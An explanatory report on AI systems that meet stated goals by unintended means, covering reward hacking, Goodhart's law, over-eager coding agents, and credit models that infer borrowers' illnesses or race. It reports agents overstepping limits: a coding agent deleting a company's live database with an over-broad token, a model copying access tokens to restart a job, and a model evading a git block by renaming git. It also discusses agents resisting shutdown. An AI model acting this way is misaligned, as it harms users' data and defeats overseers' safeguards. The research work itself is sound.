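# AI systems that reach broad goals by unintended means: near-term failures and the research on preventing them

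## What counts as reaching a goal by unintended means

A machine learning system reaches a goal by unintended means when it does what someone asked, or scores well on the measure someone set, in a way that person did not want. For example, an AI assistant asked to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of a password file along with the junk. A bank's model might identify reliable borrowers partly by inferring which applicants are ill. Each system may look like a success by the measure its owner set. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with harm that AI systems cause against their makers' wishes, have studied such failures under various names for more than a decade.

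### Training, goals and agents

Most machine learning starts with a statistical model, a formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. The designer also writes an objective function, which scores the model's performance as a single number. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the usual version as a measure of error, and training adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce it. For a model that looks for traffic lights in photographs, the error might be the share of photographs it labels wrongly. In reinforcement learning, the system instead takes a series of actions and gets a reward that depends on how they turned out, and training pushes it towards actions that bring more reward. In both cases, training doesn't account for anything the number leaves out.

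Suppose a lender trains a model to minimise defaults, using past borrowers' spending histories and repayment records. The model might learn to associate a certain pattern of pharmacy purchases with missed payments, because people who fall seriously ill often lose income. It would then score applicants with that pattern as bad risks. Defaults would fall, as the lender wanted, but the lender would be refusing credit to sick people because of illnesses they never disclosed.

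Deducing a private fact from data that does not state it is a sensitive inference, and nothing in the lender's objective discouraged it. The lender wanted fewer defaults by means it could defend to a customer or a court, but it never wrote down the requirement about means. The *intended goal* is what the person who sets the task wants, including unstated limits. The *stated goal* is the instruction, score or quantity to predict that the system receives. It is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person wants.

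The designer's intention, the formula written to express it, and the system's actual behavior can all differ. Rudner and Toner illustrate all three with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. The formula might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot may then behave in a way the designer didn't intend, either because the formula omits something that matters or because training failed to produce the behavior that a perfectly good formula specifies.

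The lender's model only produces a predictive score, which a loan officer or another program acts on. An *agent* takes actions itself. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses the word for systems that "perceive and act in some environment". In 2026 it mostly means a language model that can run commands, edit files or fill in web forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, developers make an agent by training a model on a huge number of examples, refining it with rewards and penalties, and then building software around it, which the report calls scaffolding, so that it can plan, pursue goals and interact with the world. This software is also commonly called the *harness*, and it also controls when the model must stop and ask permission.

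A loan officer can catch a bad score before it does any damage, but an agent can delete a file before anyone looks. Someone using an agent also states the goal differently, by typing a request instead of writing an objective function. The agent interprets that request using habits it learned in training that someone else designed. There are therefore two stated goals, the reward used in training and the user's request, and each can miss what the person behind it wanted.

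### Faulty systems and over-eager ones

A faulty system does what its objective or training data specify, but the objective or the data are wrong. Russell and his co-authors borrow a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

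Rudner and Toner describe a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars, trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The goal was to find strong candidates, but the objective rewarded resemblance to past recruits, a close but inadequate proxy. The model reproduced the gender disparity in Amazon's hiring and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to notice, and it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

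An over-eager system understands the task well enough and is working for the user, but it takes actions that a reasonable user would not expect, some of them reckless. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish this from scheming and sabotage, in which a model works towards ends at odds with the user's.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats unintended means as a question of authorisation. Its leading example is a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last, .env.old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, while an over-eager one tidies the folder but deletes .env.old too.

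The researchers' formal definition of an *over-eager action* has two parts. The action must fall outside the *authorised scope*, the set of actions that the request permits explicitly or by ordinary understanding. It must also either change something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or read from a place the researchers had listed as sensitive, such as the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. Plans that the agent never carries out do not count. The action does not have to cause harm, so deleting a file nobody would miss still counts if the request did not cover it.

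"Ordinary understanding" is hard to apply because nobody who asks for a tidy folder lists the files that must be kept. Qu and colleagues set the boundary for each test in advance. Lim and Neo let an automated judge decide, and it can flag a verdict as a tough call when the action is close to the limit of what the user asked for. Both methods work for deleted passwords, but neither resolves less clear cases, such as an agent that fixes a second bug while repairing the first.

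In practice, the two failures need different fixes. Fixing the vacuum cleaner means rewriting its objective, whereas the request to clean up the folder needed no rewriting, since a sensible human assistant would have followed it safely. But the two kinds of failure can overlap. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K3, reported what it called excessive proactiveness in that model and, according to Lim and Neo, speculated that it came from training on long tasks. If so, behaviour that looks over-eager to the user is also a fault in the training, which may have rewarded finishing the task without sufficiently penalising unauthorised actions along the way.

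### Misuse, attack and incompetence

In misuse, a person intends the harm. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the 2026 safety report's category as someone intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. A lender that bought a model to find and refuse sick applicants would be misusing it. The lender in the example did not know its model was doing this. If it found out and carried on, it would be much closer to misuse, even though the model had not changed.

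Attacks come from outsiders, and Russell and colleagues classify them under security, the prevention of deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. An agent that deletes files because it followed such instructions has a security problem, whereas over-eagerness does not require an outsider.

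Incompetence is harder to distinguish from reaching a goal by unintended means, because the damage looks the same. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. Clearing the folder was part of the job, but the agent did it badly because it misunderstood how the file system worked.

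The loss of a database at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, is a borderline case. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task for the company's founder, Jer Crane, when it ran into mismatched credentials. The agent found an access token with wider powers than the company had realised, and used it to delete a storage volume at the firm's cloud provider. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, a single command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. In an explanation reprinted in Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test version of the system.

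The agent's wrong guess was incompetence, and its unrequested deletion was over-eagerness. The case is mainly one of over-eagerness, because the agent would have exceeded its task even if it had guessed correctly. A model's later explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it acted, but this classification relies only on the task Crane described and what the agent did.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

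Much of the vocabulary for these failures goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper discusses *accidents*, in which a human designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. By that definition, the lender's refusals are an accident only as long as the lender has not foreseen them, and a deletion that goes further than intended but does no damage is not an accident. The definition also assumes that the person with the task in mind is the system's designer. That was a natural assumption in 2016, but with today's agents that person is usually a customer.

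The paper sorts accidents by where in the process the mistake occurs, and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, and two problems follow from that:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A *side effect* is a change that the system causes and that the stated goal neither rewards nor penalises.
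- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something it cannot see through. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the score.

The designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones. It could get this right every time by asking everyone in the building about every object, but Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, said in an interview that no one would sell such a robot (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). The paper calls the problem of getting good behaviour out of limited checking *scalable oversight*.

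Finally, the learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. *Safe exploration* fails when a robot trying out mopping strategies puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a problem when a robot that learned to work in an office applies the same habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking are the problems most directly related to unintended means. Amodei and colleagues observe that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A better-trained robot would stop putting mops into electrical sockets, but it would also find more ways to satisfy a bad score. Failures of exploration and distributional shift are closer to incompetence, and progress in machine learning should help with both. Oversight matters here mainly because it is the obvious remedy and takes people's time.

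The two problems differ in whether the task gets done. The robot that breaks the vase causes damage outside its task but still does the cleaning, while the robot that switches off its vision cleans nothing. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the paper points out that the same robot might short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. These disruptions are also likely to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them. The paper suggests that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The lender's objective is incomplete in the same way, because it counts defaults but places no limits on how the model predicts them.

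Amodei told his interviewer that people make sure the rest of the world is all right while they carry out a task, and that the machines of the day lacked the common sense to do so. This claim about machines is the part of the 2016 picture that has aged most. The PocketOS agent could quote the rule against destructive commands after it had run one. Over-eagerness needs its own description because the agent's failure was no longer simply a matter of not knowing the constraint.

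### What "near-term" meant in 2015 and 2016

These writers were working while a more prominent debate focused on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. By "near-term" they meant systems already in use or a few years away. In the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), Amodei described his subject as the systems "we're building now or likely to build in the next few years", and the page's introduction referred to the next five to ten years. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, Baum (2016) listed the near-term problems as automated race and gender bias, excessive violence from military robots, and injuries from machines such as self-driving cars, but did not include office software that deletes its owner's files.

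Researchers differed on whether the wrong-objective problem was a short-term or long-term concern. Russell and colleagues, whose article first appeared in 2015, included the vacuum cleaner example among their short-term priorities. Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) treats brittle and opaque models as the short-term worry, and discusses over-narrow goals and hard-to-predict agents as risks of much more capable systems. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Google's announcement of the accidents paper, calls all five problems in that paper "minor issues today".

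Ten years later, these failures occur in ordinary office work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more common, amid mounting incidents. Lim and Neo collect examples from the developers' own reports. A user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. When a safeguard blocked the programming tool git, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around it by giving git another name. Anthropic describes such attempts as rare. Both companies found their cases by monitoring internal traffic that independent researchers cannot see, so to learn how often this happens, outsiders have to rely on what the developers report or build their own tests.

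## Why a stated goal leaves room for harm: the theory

A system that optimises an objective gives no weight to whatever the objective leaves out. The lender's model counts only defaults, so its objective favours inferring applicants' illnesses only when that improves accuracy, but even a tiny improvement is enough.

In a 1960 *Science* article on the consequences of automation, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who start a machine and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire. His warning applies when nobody can step in after the machine starts, and much of the later theory depends on that condition.

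The theory also draws on economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exam marks, which track knowledge until students have strong enough reasons to cheat. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the wording to Keith Hoskin and its fame to Marilyn Strathern.

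### A lender that counts only profit

Suppose the lender can train its model on one of three kinds of data. The invented figures below measure privacy harm in the same units as profit, so one unit of harm cancels one unit of profit in the lender's intended goal.

| Data | Profit | Privacy harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Credit file | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| B. Phone records | 104 | 40 | 64 |
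| C. Purchases that reveal illness | 106 | 90 | 16 |

A system that maximises profit picks C. Compared with the credit file, C earns 6 more units of profit and does 85 more units of harm. The system would still pick C if C earned only 104.01 units of profit.

Now suppose the lender subtracts a penalty for harm from each score. At 0.1 per unit of harm, the three scores become 99.5, 100 and 97, and the system picks phone records. At 0.2, they become 99, 96 and 88, and it picks the credit file. That penalty is a fifth of the weight the lender actually gives to harm, so a rough penalty can be good enough when the harm is large and the extra profit is small.

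The penalty has to cover the right harm, though. Suppose the lender has had a scandal over phone records and applies the full penalty only to harm from phone records. B drops to 64, C stays at 106, and the system still picks C. Banning phone records completely wouldn't change that choice either. To do better, the lender would have to know about the illness problem before the system found it.

### What happens to the values an objective omits

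*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this kind of trade into a general result. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values, which for the lender might be profit and privacy. More of any attribute makes the person better off but uses up a limited resource, so once the resource runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and it keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as possible.

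Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute such as privacy were still above its floor in that state, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase profit. This would raise the robot's objective, so the state could not have been final.

How much harm this does depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. The paper's example is a content platform whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can drop below zero, the best arrangement has 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1,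 which is poor but not catastrophic. In the paper's simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, total value rises at first and later falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first condition is that, for any level of well-being, however low, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Here that means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough. When both hold, completely optimising any incomplete objective leaves the person at or below the given level. Without compactness, at least one incomplete objective avoids this outcome.

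The argument runs as follows:

1. Among all the states that are at least as good as the chosen level, take the one that the robot's objective scores highest. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. From that state, the robot can still give up some of an omitted attribute and gain a little of one that counts.
3. The highest possible score therefore lies outside the acceptable states, and a robot that pursues it has to leave them.

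Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the compactness condition. Each extra unit of profit adds less value than the one before, while each further loss of privacy does at least as much harm as the last.

The theorem assumes that the lender can always gain something by giving up more of borrowers' privacy, which is doubtful. Some private facts have nothing to do with repayment, so a model gains nothing by inferring them. We would have to study real lending data to learn how often a large intrusion brings a small gain. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, and the incomplete objective could still do a lot of good for a long time before then.

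### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxy rewards that are guaranteed never to rise while the true reward falls. They study reinforcement learning with a finite number of situations and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. T(x) is the expected true reward of policy x, and P(x) is its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to each other if there are policies x and y such that P(x) > P(y) but T(x) < T(y). The guarantee holds if no such pair exists.

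Some omissions pass this test. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally to the owner. An instruction to clean the attic and bedroom omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because no plan scores strictly higher under it than a plan the owner strictly prefers. An instruction to clean only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

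But this only works if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The main theorem covers policies that can involve chance. Over the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same reward, which makes it useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so no genuine simplification is possible.

The loan figures show why. Suppose a crude score gives the credit file and phone records 1 each, and the illness-revealing purchases 0. Among these three choices, the score never ranks one above another that has higher profit minus harm. Now suppose the lender uses the credit file for nine in ten applicants, picked at random, and the purchases for the rest. This mixture averages 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 16 = 87.1 in profit minus harm, compared with 64 for phone records, but its score is 0.9, while phone records score 1. A system that started from the mixture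 and raised its score could end up with phone records, leaving the lender worse off.

The general argument uses mixtures in the same way. If two useful rewards never contradict each other, they must share a best policy and a worst one. Mixing those two policies in varying proportions gives a scale from worst to best, on which each reward places every other policy. Suppose the true reward places a policy at 60% and the proxy places it at 40%. The 50% mixture is worse than that policy by the true reward but better by the proxy, so the rewards contradict each other. To avoid this, the two rewards must place every policy at the same point. This version covers policies that can toss a coin at the start and then stick with the result. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that depend only on the current situation, using the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often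 each action occurs in each situation.

A proxy can be hackable without ever being hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even over policies the system would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition, closer to what someone deploying a system, such as a lender, would worry about. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the existing one.

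### Theory from 2026: more detail and more tools

A designer might try to fix omissions by writing a longer objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how long it would have to be. The paper studies objectives that score only outcomes, that the designer fixes in advance, and that an extremely capable agent maximises with full knowledge of its surroundings. In this model, an agent that acts at random is harmless, much as an untrained robot just falls over, but one that pursues an arbitrary goal with great skill causes a catastrophe.

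For an agent to be safe, its objective must contain a minimum number of bits of information about what the designer wants. This lower bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to specify a single safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list, since most will turn out to be unattainable and the agent needs alternatives. For a coding agent, the paper suggests that one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

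These numbers depend on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, people's values are related across outcomes. A lender that learns an applicant is angry about the exposure of a cancer diagnosis can guess how a diabetic would feel about a similar exposure. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argues that the list stays long if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The bound also doesn't cover objectives that apply directly to actions, such as a rule against using purchase histories or a limit on an agent's authorised scope.

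*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, work has many dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has limited effort to divide among them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's real goal, which it has absorbed to some degree. If effort has diminishing returns, the system puts less of it into the unevaluated dimensions than the designer would choose.

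The paper then considers tools. A developer has to check each tool and each pair of tools that interact, because an agent can use both tools correctly and still pass the wrong output from one to the other. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210. If a developer went from ten tools to twenty and doubled its checks from 20 to 40, its coverage would fall from 36% to 19%.

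That is a good reason to expect more gaps in the evaluation of agents than of chatbots. The paper also concludes that hacking gets worse without bound as the number of tools grows, but this doesn't follow from its model. In that model, a system that nobody evaluated would respond only to its absorbed version of the designer's goal, and would divide its effort exactly as the designer wished. Lower coverage therefore doesn't always increase distortion. Whether it does depends on how strongly the remaining checks pull effort away from everything else.

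### Limited optimisation, fewer options and revised objectives

All of these results assume a capable optimiser, a wide choice of behaviour or an objective that never changes. Each assumption can be relaxed.

Weaker optimisation often reduces the harm. In the loan example, a search that stopped at phone records would do 40 units of harm instead of 90. Karwowski and colleagues measured the effect in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at varying distances from it. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

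Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, a system that increases the proxy reward will at first increase the true reward too. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

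A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can therefore stop training before any true reward within that angle could start to fall. Stopping early prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. If the designer's estimate of the angle is too small, the protection can fail completely.

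Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the objective carries, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation that together beat the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The proof does not give a method for finding that proxy or strength.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, even one that differs from the true reward. But the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down. Restricting the system instead to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those sets still contain enough mixtures for the impossibility theorem to apply.

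Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a different restriction, under which a robot must leave unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for the person. Impact penalties rest on this reasoning, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written out.

Letting a person revise the objective removes Wiener's condition. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can issue a new objective or switch the robot off. These checks aren't enough by themselves, because a robot that wastes resources could destroy a great deal of privacy for almost no profit before the first one. In the worst case, then, the only safe move is to switch the robot off immediately.

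The outlook improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up an attribute without using the resources this frees. The person then writes an objective around the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. For small enough changes, every gain on that objective is a true gain, and the person revises the objective before the robot goes too far. This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions. A lender that reviews its model every quarter might meet the first requirement, but an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds does not unless something makes it wait.

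A later result weakens the demand on the designer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired through feedback cannot be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, so the policy that maximises it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proxy may still contradict the true reward in some cases, but a lender might accept that guarantee.

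### The case for capping optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation itself, because patching objectives is not enough. In their view, there will always be a gap between what the developer wants and what the system does, for two reasons. First, a trained model never satisfies its objective perfectly, because the model can represent only some functions, the data are finite, and the search for good parameters stops short of the best ones. Second, the objective is never quite what the developer meant, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other.

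Whether the gap between a stated goal and the intended one is dangerous depends on how the error is distributed. If we choose among many candidate systems by a score that equals true value plus error, a top score may reflect high value or a large error. When extreme errors are more common than extreme values, meaning the error has the heavier tail, stricter selection mostly picks systems with large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error.

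Maier and colleagues argue that measuring this tail would require a formula for the true goal, which nobody has, so nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful. They consider the strong form a plausible default because a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that its objective doesn't cover. They add that the damage could be irreversible, since capable agents would have reasons to resist being switched off or modified, as either would interfere with almost any goal. They propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

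The best reply comes from a paper published a year earlier, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). It proves that if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, more optimisation keeps increasing true value without limit, so a cap would only reduce it. The researchers also tested actual reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They had one score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and tested two on 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one of the random-token tests was ambiguous.

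This evidence is limited. The reward models were small by today's standards, light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of value. But Maier and colleagues' default assumption is also uncertain. In Kwa and colleagues' model, even heavy-tailed errors leave the true value about where it was before optimisation, as long as they are independent of it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the true value sinks towards its minimum, but in that case large errors tend to occur where true value is low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's trade-offs are one reason to expect this pattern in practice, because a system that sacrifices privacy to increase profit produces a large error and low true value together, but it is unknown whether the pattern is usual.

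Kwa and colleagues also showed that a cap developers already use can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, which is when a cap matters most. Developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The model can still earn an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an absurdly overrated answer. Its behaviour barely changes by that measure, and it is no more useful than before. The kind of cap therefore matters, because a limit that permits only a small change can still allow a large failure.

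It is also hard to decide where to set a cap, because nobody can tell whether a given limit is safe without knowing the point at which optimisation turns harmful. Maier and colleagues could answer that less optimisation is still safer when a mistake would be permanent, and that argument is strong for a system that resists correction. A lender has less reason to accept a fixed cap in place of regular revision, because it can test its model against complaints and audits and withdraw it when it goes wrong, although applicants refused before then will still have lost their loans.

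## Automated lending: evidence on privacy and on unintended criteria

Lenders have used statistical models to choose borrowers for decades, and they keep records of who repaid. Researchers can use those records to check whether a model scored only on defaults intrudes on borrowers' privacy or relies on criteria its owner would not approve of. Economists have studied real loan files, other researchers have given language models made-up applications, and courts and regulators have handled complaints from rejected applicants.

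### From past loans to a refusal

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and collects the money afterwards, so each sale is a short loan. Their data cover 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016. A credit model of this kind takes five steps to build and use:

1. The lender gathers past loans and records what became of them.
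2. It labels each loan as repaid or defaulted. The shop's customers have 14 days to pay and then get three reminders. If they still haven't paid, the purchase counts as a default and a debt collector takes over, on average three and a half months after the order.
3. It chooses the input fields, the facts about each customer that the model may use. The shop had a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's repayment histories, and ten facts about how the customer had used its website.
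4. A statistical method gives each field a weight and combines the fields into a score, in this case an estimated probability of default. In Berg and colleagues' model, a typing error in the customer's email address multiplies the odds of default by about five, which turns a 1% risk into a 5% risk.
5. The lender sets a cut-off. The shop screened out customers whose predicted default rate was above 10%.

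The default label is already a proxy, because it covers both people who never meant to pay and people who ran out of money. Between 10% and 15% of the shop's defaults were fraud. The shop also couldn't learn whether the customers it screened out would have repaid.

Privacy can fail at the third step, when someone chooses the model's inputs, or at the fourth, when training gives weight to a harmless-looking field because it is a proxy for a private fact. Anyone who reads the list of inputs can see the first kind of failure. Detecting the second requires testing the finished model, and even testing sometimes misses it.

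### What a phone and an email address give away

Berg and colleagues call the ten website facts a digital footprint. The facts include the customer's device and operating system, the email provider, the time of day, and whether the customer typed their name without capital letters. Another is whether the customer's settings blocked tracking, so refusing to share some of the other facts also provided data.

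The average default rate among customers with a bureau score was 0.94%, but it varied a lot with these fields:

| Customer group | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Mac computer and T-Online email address | 0.36% |
| T-Online email address | 0.51% |
| Apple iOS device | 1.07% |
| Android device | 1.79% |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% |
| Order placed at night | 1.97% |
| Android device and Yahoo email address | 4.30% |
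| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% |

The usual measure of a credit score's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUC was 68.3% for the bureau score, 69.6% for the ten footprint fields, and 73.6% for the two together. In the journal version, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) claim that the footprint matches the bureau score, which is slightly weaker than the draft's claim that it equals or exceeds that score.

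That is a large gain from data that cost almost nothing to collect. The footprint worked about as well for customers with no bureau score, so it could also help people without a credit history to borrow.

To explain why the footprint works, Berg and colleagues point to earlier research in which owning an Apple device was one of the best predictors of a high income. T-Online addresses came with a package of internet, telephone and television that mostly attracted richer customers. The footprint can therefore stand in for income, which the shop did not have in its data. Berg and colleagues also suggest that shopping at night reveals something about self-control.

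These explanations are plausible, but the dataset has no measure of income or self-control to check them against. It shows that trivial fields predict default, but gives only indirect evidence that they do so by revealing private facts. It provides no evidence about illness, which the lender in this report's running example would most want to avoid inferring. More broadly, Berg and colleagues worry that people who know lenders are watching may become afraid to express their personality online.

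### How a model rebuilds a trait that the lender removed

Deleting a sensitive field often fails to remove its influence. Suppose serious illness adds 10 percentage points to the chance of default, and a certain pattern of pharmacy purchases has no effect of its own. If 40% of applicants with the pattern are ill, compared with 10% of the rest, applicants with the pattern will default 3 percentage points more often (30% of 10). If the lender deletes the illness field, a model trained on the remaining data will associate those 3 points with the pattern.

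Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and in a linear model it has a simple formula. If the deleted trait raises default by *b*, a remaining field raises it by *c*, and the trait rises by *d* for each unit of that field, the field ends up with a weight of *c* + *bd*. In the pharmacy example *c* is zero, so the field's whole weight comes from its association with illness.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose one applicant in ten is ill, so the odds of illness are 1 to 9, and each of three purchase patterns is three times as common among ill people as among healthy ones. If the patterns are otherwise unrelated, an applicant who shows all three has odds of 27 to 9, or a 75% chance of being ill, while any one pattern alone raises the chance only to 25%. A lending model can therefore penalize applicants who are probably ill without labeling them as ill, because it only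 needs to count each pattern against them.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, call this triangulation and distinguish it from a second effect, which arises because machine learning models can fit more complicated relationships than older models. For example, if default risk climbs steeply only below a certain income, a flexible model will capture that, and groups with more people below that income will get worse scores even if the model has not inferred who belongs to which group.

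"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" compares predictions of US mortgage defaults from older methods and from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning, and in a simulated market the new models widened the differences in interest rates between groups. Most of the change came from the new models' flexibility in fitting the data, not from triangulation, which means inferring a borrower's group from other variables. So when a new model treats a group worse, we can't conclude that it has inferred who belongs to that group. The same gap could justify separate concerns about privacy and fairness.

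A model can also infer a trait inaccurately from other data. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had access to every input field used by a large US lending platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. Like other US lenders, the platform leaves race and gender out of its model. For auditing, it estimated each borrower's race and gender from names and addresses, and the researchers used these estimates to compare the profit on 79,251 loans from 2019.

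The test assumes that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this measure, the platform was undercharging Black borrowers and overcharging women relative to how often they defaulted. The lender's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans doesn't explain the gaps, because Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so loans to them should have returned more.

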